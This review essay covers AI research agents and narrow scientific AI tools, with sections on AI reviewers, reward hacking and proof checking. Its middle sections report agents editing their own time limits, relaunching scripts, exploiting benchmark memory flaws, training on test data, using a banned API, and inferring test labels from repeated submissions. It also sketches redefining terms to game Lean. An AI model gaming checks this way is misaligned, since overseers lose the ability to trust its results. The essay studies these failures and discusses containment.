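Peer reviewers miss many errors. Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of several papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper. Reviewers also disagree about which papers to accept, as the 2021 NeurIPS experiment showed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment, from 2014, in which a second committee rejected 49.5% of the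 papers that the first had accepted.

Authors usually check their own work before anyone else sees it, which is partly why human science works as well as it does. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that publication systems depend on this check, and that it disappears once a researcher's agents produce more than the researcher can read.

### Why checking becomes the bottleneck

A small calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose agents write 100 papers, of which 16 are sound. This is close to the share of papers that passed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, 21 of 135. An AI reviewer then passes 83% of the sound papers and 45% of the rest, the Automated Reviewer's rates on older conference submissions. The share of accepted papers that are sound is

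$$\frac{16 \times 0.83}{16 \times 0.83 + 84 \times 0.45} = \frac{13.3}{51.1} \approx 26\%.$$

These rates come from different studies. One counted papers free of integrity faults, and the other counted papers that a conference accepted. The 26% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real system.

The share of accepted papers that are sound depends far more on how well the reviewer rejects bad work than on how well it recognizes good work. A reviewer that passed every sound paper would raise the share only to 30%, while one that passed just 5% of the unsound papers would raise it to 76%. Better authors also help a great deal. If 11 in 15 papers were sound, as with GPT-6 Astra, about 84% of the papers accepted by the original AI reviewer would be sound.

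In the original example, somebody still has to read 51 accepted papers to find the 13 sound ones. At three working days each, which Gusev and Bernal Neira allow for their own drafts, this would take about 153 working days, or more than 11 per sound paper. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took about 14 hours on average to write a paper, and many agents can work at once.

Automated grading can be fast, but setting it up takes human work. The judge in *Into the Unknown* graded all 135 papers in about 63 hours. Before that, the scientists set conditions for each problem and made 112 corrections to the task descriptions and grading questions that an AI agent had drafted. If every paper had its own question, somebody would have to do this work for each paper.

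The delay is worse when the check is a laboratory experiment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as expensive and time-consuming. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls how to validate AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

An obvious response is to have AI do more of the checking, and AI reviewers are better than their reputation suggests. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote others.

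The AI criticisms were correct 82% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 92.3% for each paper's best human reviewer and 79.1% for the worst. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms tended to matter more. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer. The comparison may slightly favor the AI reviewers, because they could make at most five points per paper and had no need to list minor ones. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had.

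The AI reviewers often lacked knowledge of a subfield's methods, lost track of details across long papers and supplementary files, and exaggerated minor problems. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans, so a second AI reviewer would probably miss many of the same problems as the first.

Kim and colleagues measured whether the reviewers' criticisms were right, so their results don't show how many faults the reviewers missed. The papers were also human work that ended up in selective journals, so few are likely to have contained invented data.

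Agents4Science used AI reviewers to assess papers written mainly by AI. The reviewers caught one paper that named two different genes as its top marker, and another that gave one value in the text and a different one in a table. They were less reliable at judging overall quality. On a six-point scale, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. Gemini's review called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it either had unfinished experiments or included only the favorable results.

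The reviewer built into the first version of The AI Scientist recommended rejecting all seven papers in Beel and colleagues' test. It often fairly criticized the single small dataset, but it overlooked missing sections and flawed experiments, including the most serious faults the researchers found.

That reviewer worked only from the text of a paper. The judges in *MLR-Bench* and *Into the Unknown* could also see the code and the logs, which is probably the main reason they found so much fabrication. The agents' journal in the 936-agent experiment improved its reviews in a similar way, by turning criticisms into programs and running them. *AutoResearch* (2026) uses reviewers that see the research record but not the reasoning of the agent that did the work. It had five confirmed issues, compared with 11 to 27 for rival systems, but its developer ran the test, which covered only one task.

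A judge with access to the records can still miss flaws. In one *Into the Unknown* paper, the judge was satisfied that the agent had compared its method with earlier ones. The scientist agreed, but objected that the comparisons did not explain why the new method was designed as it was. Lee and colleagues conclude that experts still have to make such judgments.

Scientists already spend a good deal of time checking AI output. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom and published the results in September 2026. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The survey covered AI use in general, most of which is far less autonomous than an AI scientist system. In the survey's own report, *AI in Science* by Codreanu and colleagues, about 41% of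 the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

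## Do these systems game the measures they are judged by?

Some wrong results are plain errors, and others come from reward hacking. It helps to tell them apart, because a more capable model may make fewer errors but find more flaws in its score. A case is reward hacking if it meets three conditions:

1. The score rises.
2. The result that the score was meant to capture does not improve, or improves much less.
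3. The gap comes from the way the score works.

OpenScientist read empty spreadsheet cells as zeros, which was a plain error because no score rewarded it. The Kimi K3 agents in Sakana AI's mathematics study met all three conditions when they raised their reported accuracy by changing the test rather than the training method. The conditions don't include intent, which is hard to establish from a log.

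### The AI Scientist's time limit

The best-known case is from 2024, when the first version of The AI Scientist had two hours to run each experiment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the builders' own account. When one experiment ran out of time, the system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making its program faster. In another run, it added a command that made the experiment script relaunch itself repeatedly until a person had to intervene. In a third, it saved a copy of its model at every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

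The blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* presents these episodes as a harmless early example of an AI acquiring resources to reach its goal. A reader who had read the released code disagreed in a comment. The system's job was to edit a file of experiment code, and the time limit it changed seems to have been in that file. A separate program, which the system could not edit, ran the file. The released instructions did not mention the limit or tell the system to leave it alone. The relaunching script may also have come from a misunderstanding. The instructions said "we will run the command" after each change, and the model may have misinterpreted this as a requirement for its own code.

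The comment is persuasive but partly guesswork. The released version keeps the time limit in the separate program, so the commenter had to infer the earlier arrangement from a variable name in a screenshot. The builders say they gave the system a two-hour budget but don't mention a rule against changing it.

By the three conditions, none of these episodes is a clear case of reward hacking. Extending the limit makes an experiment more likely to finish, but a four-hour experiment can be just as sound as a two-hour one. The relaunching script and the extra copies did not raise any score. The episodes do show the need for containment, since a time limit does little to constrain an agent that can edit it. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a later system with better containment, in which the container that runs the code enforces the limit. The agent's instructions state the limit, 7,200 seconds,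 and tell it to use less data if an experiment runs too long.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer is a much clearer case. It rewrites kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, to make them run faster. In February 2025 the company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In a later correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologized and promised to revise the paper.

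*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, the group that made the benchmark, describes a common exploit. The evaluation compares a new kernel's output with that of a trusted program. If the new kernel does nothing, the evaluation may read a correct answer still in memory and count it as the kernel's output. The kernel also gets an excellent score because doing nothing is very fast.

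The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports that the system's kernels ran an average of 3.13 times as fast as PyTorch on 200 of the benchmark's tasks. Excluding the tasks with loopholes reduced the average to 1.49 times, although some of the improvements on those tasks may have been real. Individual kernels had reached fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

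Some of the benchmark's tasks had correct answers so small that rounding errors could exceed them. The benchmark also tested each kernel on only one input configuration, so a kernel could pass without working on any other. Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark with varied inputs and several ways of measuring speed. Their system still sped up kernels by up to 2.5 times on it, so it could do real optimization as well as exploit loopholes.

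This case meets all three conditions, even though people had defined both the task and the score. A program computed the score, but the check was not strict because the kernels being scored could influence the result.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a piece of AI research to do. Each agent started with a small base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The agent had ten hours on one GPU to train the model to do well on a particular benchmark, such as a set of coding problems. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations.

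The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own trained versions. Much of this gain may come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, because showing the untrained models a few worked examples gave an average of 18.1%. But on one benchmark, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a model to 89%, above the 67% scored by the version that Google, the model's developer, had trained for general use.

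The rules banned training on test questions, submitting a different model and changing the evaluation code. An AI judge examined each run. When it detected cheating, it gave the run the base model's score, so detected cheating does not inflate these averages. In an extended audit, the judge flagged 23 cases across five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 of these in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

Rank and colleagues use "reward hacking" broadly, to include breaking the rules on API use. The three conditions separate the behaviors they found more finely:

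| What the agent did | Did the trained model really improve? | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test questions, in one case repeating them ten times | Probably much less than its score | Yes |
| Submitted the developer's finished model as its own work | No, the agent had not trained it | Yes |
| Studied which test questions the model got wrong, then made training data to fix those errors | Perhaps, but mostly on this test | Partly |
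| Used a forbidden API to generate training data | It could have | No, but it broke a rule |

The first row includes some apparent accidents. One benchmark's test questions are stored online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them by mistake. The resulting score is as misleading as one from deliberate cheating. Other cases are harder to explain as accidents. For example, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and changed only the function names.

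The API case shows how an agent can stop following a rule during a long run. About two and a half hours in, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate data this way. Around hour seven, after hours of failed training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see. The same kind of instruction drift appeared in the shadow evaluations.

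Rank and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that more capable agents break the rules more. They base the claim on the top scorer also having the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3%, but the judge caught it cheating on four different benchmarks in 28 runs, so its cheating rate was at least as high as that of Opus 4.6.

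### The weak-to-strong researcher

Agents did far better on another research problem, and also found more inventive ways to game it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

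$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{strong}} - A_{\text{weak}}}.$$

$A_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, $A_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and $A_{\text{method}}$ is the strong model's accuracy when trained with the method under test. If these are 60%, 80% and 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

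Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on data about which chatbot replies people prefer, and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. None of the researchers had predicted the four kinds of reward hacking they then found:

- The agents used patterns in the data that had nothing to do with the weak model's labels. In the mathematics data, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one.
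- They trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation.
- They worked out correct test labels from the scoring service.
- They ran the programs in the coding data to see which ones worked, so they needed neither the weak model nor the strong one.

The third method needs only the score. An agent submits its predictions, changes one of them and submits again. If the score goes up, the new label is correct. With 1,000 test questions and the accuracies above, one corrected answer adds 0.1 percentage points to accuracy and 0.005 to PGR. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about, which would add at most 0.025 to PGR in this example. The effect is small, but an agent could repeat this for as many questions as the service allowed.

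Picking the best seed partly rewards luck. If 20 models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best one will score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. People pick lucky seeds too, but an agent that can submit thousands of times has more chances to get a lucky score.

The 0.97 still seems to reflect some real progress. Wen and colleagues used the chat data for the main result because it was harder to game than the mathematics and coding data. They then tried two of the agents' methods on the other two datasets, allowing only the settings to change. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. But the agents could check their test scores as often as they liked, so the 0.97 was not measured on fresh data. When the team tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too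 small to distinguish from noise.

Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. At looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and the same hacks appeared. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely separate datasets. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a monitor approves each agent's code before training, and a separate evaluator keeps the held-out data away from the agents.

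### When the agent designs its own evaluation

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks. It found unprompted reward hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% of runs on task-specific ones.

To game a fixed score, an agent has to find a flaw in it or break a rule. An agent that runs a whole study can get a better result through choices that each look reasonable, such as which dataset to use and which older method to compare against. Suppose it can choose among three datasets, three measures and two older methods, for 18 possible comparisons. If its new method is worthless but each comparison independently has a 5% chance of favoring it, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{18}$, or about 60%. In practice the comparisons overlap, so the figure would be lower, but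 still well above 5%.

A check that an agent writes for its own work can also repeat the mistake it should catch. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 wrote a completion checker that overlooked the experiments its own program had left out. This meets the three conditions even if the agent was only careless, because someone reading the paper would see a passed check and have no reason to look for the missing experiments.

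A language model acting as judge can have a similar weakness. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system meant to collect programming puzzles covering many combinations of skills. One model wrote the puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle needed. In one test, the first model added comments that described simple puzzles as needing complex skills, and the second model labeled the puzzles accordingly, so most of the collection's apparent variety came from the comments. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeling model only the code. AI reviewers that read a paper without its code and logs can be misled in much the same way.

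Some agents that were free to design the evaluation did not game it. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and none of the five failure modes that Kirgis and colleagues identified is reward hacking. These evaluations involved only two papers, but they suggest that this freedom is not enough to make an agent game its evaluation. The agents may also have had less reason to, since they had no numerical score to raise.

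One remedy is to let the agent propose an evaluation but not put it into use. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own scaffold and suggest new evaluators. In its normal mode, a person must approve an evaluator before it is used. In its fully autonomous mode, the evaluator must instead pass tests on cases with known answers, a search for exploits, and an independent recheck of the final result. The system also holds back any change to itself that brings an unusually large gain so that someone can review it. This rule might have caught the 100-fold speed-ups, but it would probably not stop an agent that gained a little at a time.

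METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI security test seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This is weak evidence about research agents, because a security test rewards finding ways around barriers, and an agent may behave differently when its task is to answer a scientific question.

### Are badly specified tasks to blame?

A common reply is that these cases reveal more about the tasks than about the agents. Nobody seems to have told The AI Scientist to leave its time limit alone, the kernel benchmark rewarded programs that did nothing, and the weak-to-strong agents had unlimited submissions. Dharna and colleagues also point out that very different optimization methods, including simple evolutionary searches with no understanding of the task, find similar exploits. Reward hacking therefore doesn't require intent.

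Clearer rules help reduce gaming. In early versions of PostTrainBench, which had simpler instructions, one agent rewrote the evaluation code to raise its score and another downloaded a finished model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that several of PostTrainBench's rules look like patches added after early experiments. Rank and colleagues confirm that they updated the instructions and added the judge in response to such behavior.

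But the reply doesn't explain why the judge still found 23 violations once the rules were in place, even though the agents often restated the ban on using test data. Cheating rates also differed widely between agents. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had cheated as often as Opus 4.6, the chance of it getting no flags in even 28 runs would have been about 1%. The two ran in different scaffolds, which may explain some of the difference, but the tasks can't, because they were the same for both.

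Writing a complete specification is also harder than the reply implies. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their datasets difficult to game, but when they patched the setup, the agents found new exploits. People also leave out rules that seem too obvious to state. Dharna and colleagues describe a learned controller for a fusion reactor that kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. This was not reward hacking, because the plasma was stable. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's options. They could do this because they knew what the coils were for and could see the strain. An open-ended research agent may try things that nobody has considered, so the people writing its rules have less knowledge to guide them.

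## How do narrow tools compare, and does breadth or the check make the difference?

Narrow tools also make errors and game their scores, but their results tend to be easier to trust than those of AI scientist systems. They have a smaller space to search and usually a better check on their results, and either difference could explain this. Anyone who wants more reliable open-ended agents needs to know which difference matters more.

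### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each round it samples one program as a parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their past results. A language model generates a set of edits, which AlphaEvolve applies to the parent. It then scores the new program with the user's evaluation function and stores both the program and its score. Better programs are more likely to become parents, so small gains accumulate. Novikov and colleagues report that on their first 50 or so mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

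Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported both failures and successes. They mostly used a "search mode", where the evolving programs are search procedures. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that quickly searches millions of candidates.

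The results are new, but usually in a modest sense. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Its results also depend on what people tell it. One task was to build small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid defined by a property involving lines. In a $q \times q$ grid, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about $q \log q$ points. The team then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, without explaining how, and it found several ways to do so.

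AlphaEvolve also exploited weak scoring, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a function that is never negative, but a program can test this only at a finite number of points. A search that is rewarded for a high score may find a function that dips below zero between those points. Older evolutionary methods did similar things without language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases, and Dharna and colleagues wrote their own collection as a sequel. In one case from the 2020 paper, a program-repair tool had to fix a faulty sorting program. The test only checked whether the output was in order, so the tool produced a program that always returned an empty list.

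Systems can therefore still game the score in a narrow search space, but the problem is easier to fix because the score is a short piece of code that a person can read and tighten.

### ERA and the contest with ordinary optimizers

Google's ERA (Empirical Research Assistance) applies a similar idea to scientific software. *Nature* published the paper, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, in 2026. The user provides a well-defined problem and a measure of success. A language model then writes and rewrites programs, and a tree search selects which one to build on next.

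The search uses a rule from the family called upper confidence bounds. In its textbook form, such a rule picks the program with the largest value of

$$s_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $s_i$ is the program's score, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has already built on it, $N$ is the total number of attempts, and $c$ sets how much to explore. Suppose $N$ is 100 and $c$ is 0.15. A program that scores 0.80 after 20 attempts gets 0.87, while one that scores 0.70 after two attempts gets 0.93, so the system works on the weaker program next.

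Google Research's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance* describes ERA, a system that searches through thousands of code variants. ERA found 40 new methods for analyzing data from single cells that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models for forecasting COVID-19 hospitalizations that beat the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A system with thousands of attempts can fit the quirks of a test set unless the final data stay hidden from it, so the choice of test is important. The scores support the claim that the software works well on those measures, but they can't show that the measures capture what a biologist needs to know.

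It is less clear how much the language model adds to an ordinary optimizer. Georgiev and colleagues concede that when a score is quick to compute, the brute force of traditional methods is hard to beat, and that experts using them could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements. This matters somewhat less in search mode, where the programs AlphaEvolve writes can call classical solvers themselves. Their firmest claim is that AlphaEvolve is convenient. Setting up a problem usually took them a few hours at most, and they beat the published bound on one inequality with a cheap model for a few dollars.

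Most other comparisons are between AI systems. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results for 14 problems in matrix multiplication, which a more specialized AI system had worked on before. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source tool that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) describe a team of agents whose method for predicting how mutations affect proteins improved on the previous best model by 6.5% across 217 datasets. None of these results, nor OpenAI's protein experiment with GPT-5, includes a comparison between a language-model agent and a well-tuned classical optimizer with the same computing budget. Such a comparison would be fairly cheap to run, and it would be more useful than another comparison between agents for users with a fixed search space and a score that can be computed quickly.

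### AlphaFold's estimate of its own error

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and estimates the error in each prediction. Its best-known test was CASP, a contest in which organizers compare predictions with structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. In the 2020 round, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

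The estimate is a number from 0 to 100 for each amino acid in the chain. It predicts a measure called lDDT. For amino acid $i$, take the set $L_i$ of other amino acids within 15 ångström of it in the real structure. If $d_{ij}$ is the real distance to neighbor $j$ and $\hat d_{ij}$ is the predicted one, then

$$\mathrm{lDDT}_i = \frac{100}{4}\sum_{\tau\in\{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \frac{\#\{j\in L_i : |d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij}|<\tau\}}{|L_i|}.$$

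Suppose an amino acid has 20 neighbors, and the prediction gets 12 distances right to within 0.5 ångström, 16 to within 1, 18 to within 2 and all 20 to within 4. The amino acid's lDDT is the average of 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, or 82.5. Nobody knows the real distances for a new protein, so part of AlphaFold's network learns to predict the score by training on proteins with known structures.

These estimates are informative but imperfect. Across 10,795 protein chains, the predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.76. When Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins, 58% of the amino acids scored above 70, the usual threshold for a confident prediction. Biologists can use the scores to decide which parts to distrust, but Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's output directly with experimental data and found that even some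 very confident predictions had distorted shapes or misplaced parts. They recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

No agent discussed so far delivers anything comparable. In *FrontierChallenge*, three-quarters of the runs that fell short still ended with a claim of completion. AlphaFold is easier to calibrate because it answers the same kind of question every time, and many thousands of known structures are available for comparison. An agent that takes on a different question in every run has no such reference set.

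### GNoME's crystals

GNoME, the Google DeepMind model that helped choose the A-Lab's targets, is also narrow, but its results caused a long argument. It generates candidate crystals, mostly by altering known ones, and a neural network estimates their energy. Density functional theory, a standard approximation in quantum mechanics, gives a more accurate energy for the promising candidates, and the network is then trained again on those results. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of competing compounds made from the same elements has a lower energy.

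*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with those in earlier databases. About 381,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with each other. Laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility." Many entries were close relatives of known compounds, and many contained scarce radioactive elements. They also objected to the word "material", which they think implies a demonstrated use. The calculation also assumes that every atom has a fixed place, a weakness that was also central to the dispute over the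 A-Lab.

The 736 crystals are good evidence that GNoME's predictions can be right. We can't use them to estimate what share of the 381,000 predictions are right, because researchers make compounds that look feasible or interesting, not a random sample. The critics have the better case on usefulness, since the search didn't measure it.

GNoME also shows that a check is strict only for a particular claim. The energy calculation is a reasonable test of whether a crystal has a low calculated energy, but a loose test of whether someone has discovered a useful new material. This gap came from how people described the results, not from the search.

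### Breadth and the check as separate variables

The table separates breadth from the check by giving one example of each combination. "Broad" here means that the system may try almost any approach, whether or not it chooses its own question.

| | Strict check | Loose check |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow search | AlphaEvolve arranging spheres: a program can confirm that none overlap, so a counted record is real | The AI CUDA Engineer: programs that did nothing received high scores |
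| Broad search | Agents proving theorems in Lean: most attempts at hard problems fail, but few false proofs get through | AI scientist systems writing papers for language-model reviewers: invented numbers and overclaiming often get through |

If breadth were the main cause of unreliable results, broad systems (the bottom row) would be unreliable even with a strong check, whereas if the check were the main cause, narrow tools with a weak check (the upper right cell) would be unreliable too. Broad systems with a strong check (the lower left cell) are the most useful for telling the two causes apart, but that cell was nearly empty until 2026.

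### Broad agents under a strict check

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved a result about the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof shows that when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, some quantity in a solution can become infinite within a finite time. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17. The run produced about 130 billion tokens and, by an outside estimate, would cost a customer several million to ten million dollars.

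The proof was new, but the approach had precedents. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to make fluids break down under a rough force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude and Codex, had extended this to smooth forces for two related sets of equations and posted Lean-checked proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says that its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. A Lean check can't show where a proof's ideas came from, because it only tests whether the proof is correct.

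A month earlier, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 subagents. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line, up from about 42%. People condensed the argument before it was formalized in Lean.

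Matrix multiplication allows a comparison with a narrow tool on the same subject. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest number $\omega$ such that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, about $n^{\omega+\varepsilon}$ arithmetic operations are enough to multiply two very large $n \times n$ matrices. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two $4 \times 4$ matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Splitting large matrices repeatedly into $4 \times 4$ blocks then gives an upper bound on $\omega$ of $\log_4 48 \approx 2.79$, compared with $\log_4 49 \approx 2.81$ for Strassen's method. Other methods had already lowered the bound to about 2.37, so AlphaEvolve's result was an advance for small matrices but did not improve the best known exponent.

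Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's AI settled the exponent at exactly 9/4 in November 2026. In October, OpenAI published a method that achieves 9/4, which outside researchers have since proved independently. In November, it published a proof that no method can do better, along with a Lean formalization of the exponent. A search like AlphaEvolve's could in principle find the method, because a program can score it, but it couldn't establish that no better method exists, which requires a proof. Accepting any proof that Lean can check therefore makes far more of mathematics reachable than scoring constructions does.

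### A test that counts the failures

These are successes that companies chose to announce. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also counts failures. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 open conjectures from it that he judged difficult and interesting enough for a solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean.

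GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. At $300 an attempt, GPT-6 Astra cost about $10,000 per solution, which is cheap for a problem of this kind. With more attempts and larger budgets, it resolved three more, including the oldest on the list. That problem, from 1931, is to find how small $N$ can be if someone picks $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $N$ so that every subset has a different sum. The powers of two work, with $N = 2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that $N$ must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

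A strict check makes failed attempts much less work to deal with, though it doesn't make an agent succeed more often. Under the benchmark's rules, a failed attempt ends without an accepted proof, so nobody has to read a long, plausible and wrong paper. In *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, all 135 attempts ended in a paper, and people had to build an elaborate grading system to find out what was wrong with the papers.

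The tasks also suggest that general agents perform nearly as well as narrow ones when the check is strict. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tsoukalas and colleagues had earlier run a proof-search agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and variants, and resolved nine. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that the most elaborate version of that agent evolves incomplete proofs much as AlphaEvolve evolves programs, and hands subproblems to AlphaProof, a specialized prover. GPT-6 Astra resolved a similar share of harder problems with general tools, but it was also a newer model, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two designs.

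### Screening 700 Erdős problems without a proof checker

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that tried problems from the same website with a weaker check on the proofs. For one week in December 2025, the team ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked as open. Aletheia, which is built on Gemini Deep Think, writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and a language model checks them.

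That check reduced 700 problems to 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 63 were technically correct.
- Of those 63, only 13 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask.

Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, which left five that seemed new. The experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include both new proofs and old ones that the agent found, and because nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

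More than two-thirds of the candidates that the language model approved were wrong, and Lean would have rejected them. But a perfect Lean check would still have passed all 63 correct candidates, of which only 13 (21%) were meaningful. Feng and colleagues say the longest and hardest step was finding out whether a solution had already been published and whether it addressed the intended problem. Formal verification could not have helped with that step, during which their count of new solutions fell from nine to five.

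The 50 correct but meaningless answers mostly came from ambiguous or faulty statements. One problem was faulty in Erdős's own paper. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided much of this because Bloom selected or reviewed the formal statements before any model saw them. Someone still has to read each statement, but it is much shorter than a proof and needs only one reading, however many agents attempt the problem.

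*Bolzano* (2026) describes another search without a formal check. Its agents made 3,800 attempts at open problems from recent papers and produced a few hundred solutions, which the researchers sent to those papers' authors. Four of the confirmed solutions answered questions from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The system is useful, but it leaves much of the checking to the people who posed the questions.

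### What a proof checker cannot catch

Lean can accept a proof of something uninteresting. Suppose an agent has to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, which is an open problem. If the agent can edit the definitions, it could define "prime" to mean "odd number". The theorem would then be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof because every step follows from the definitions.

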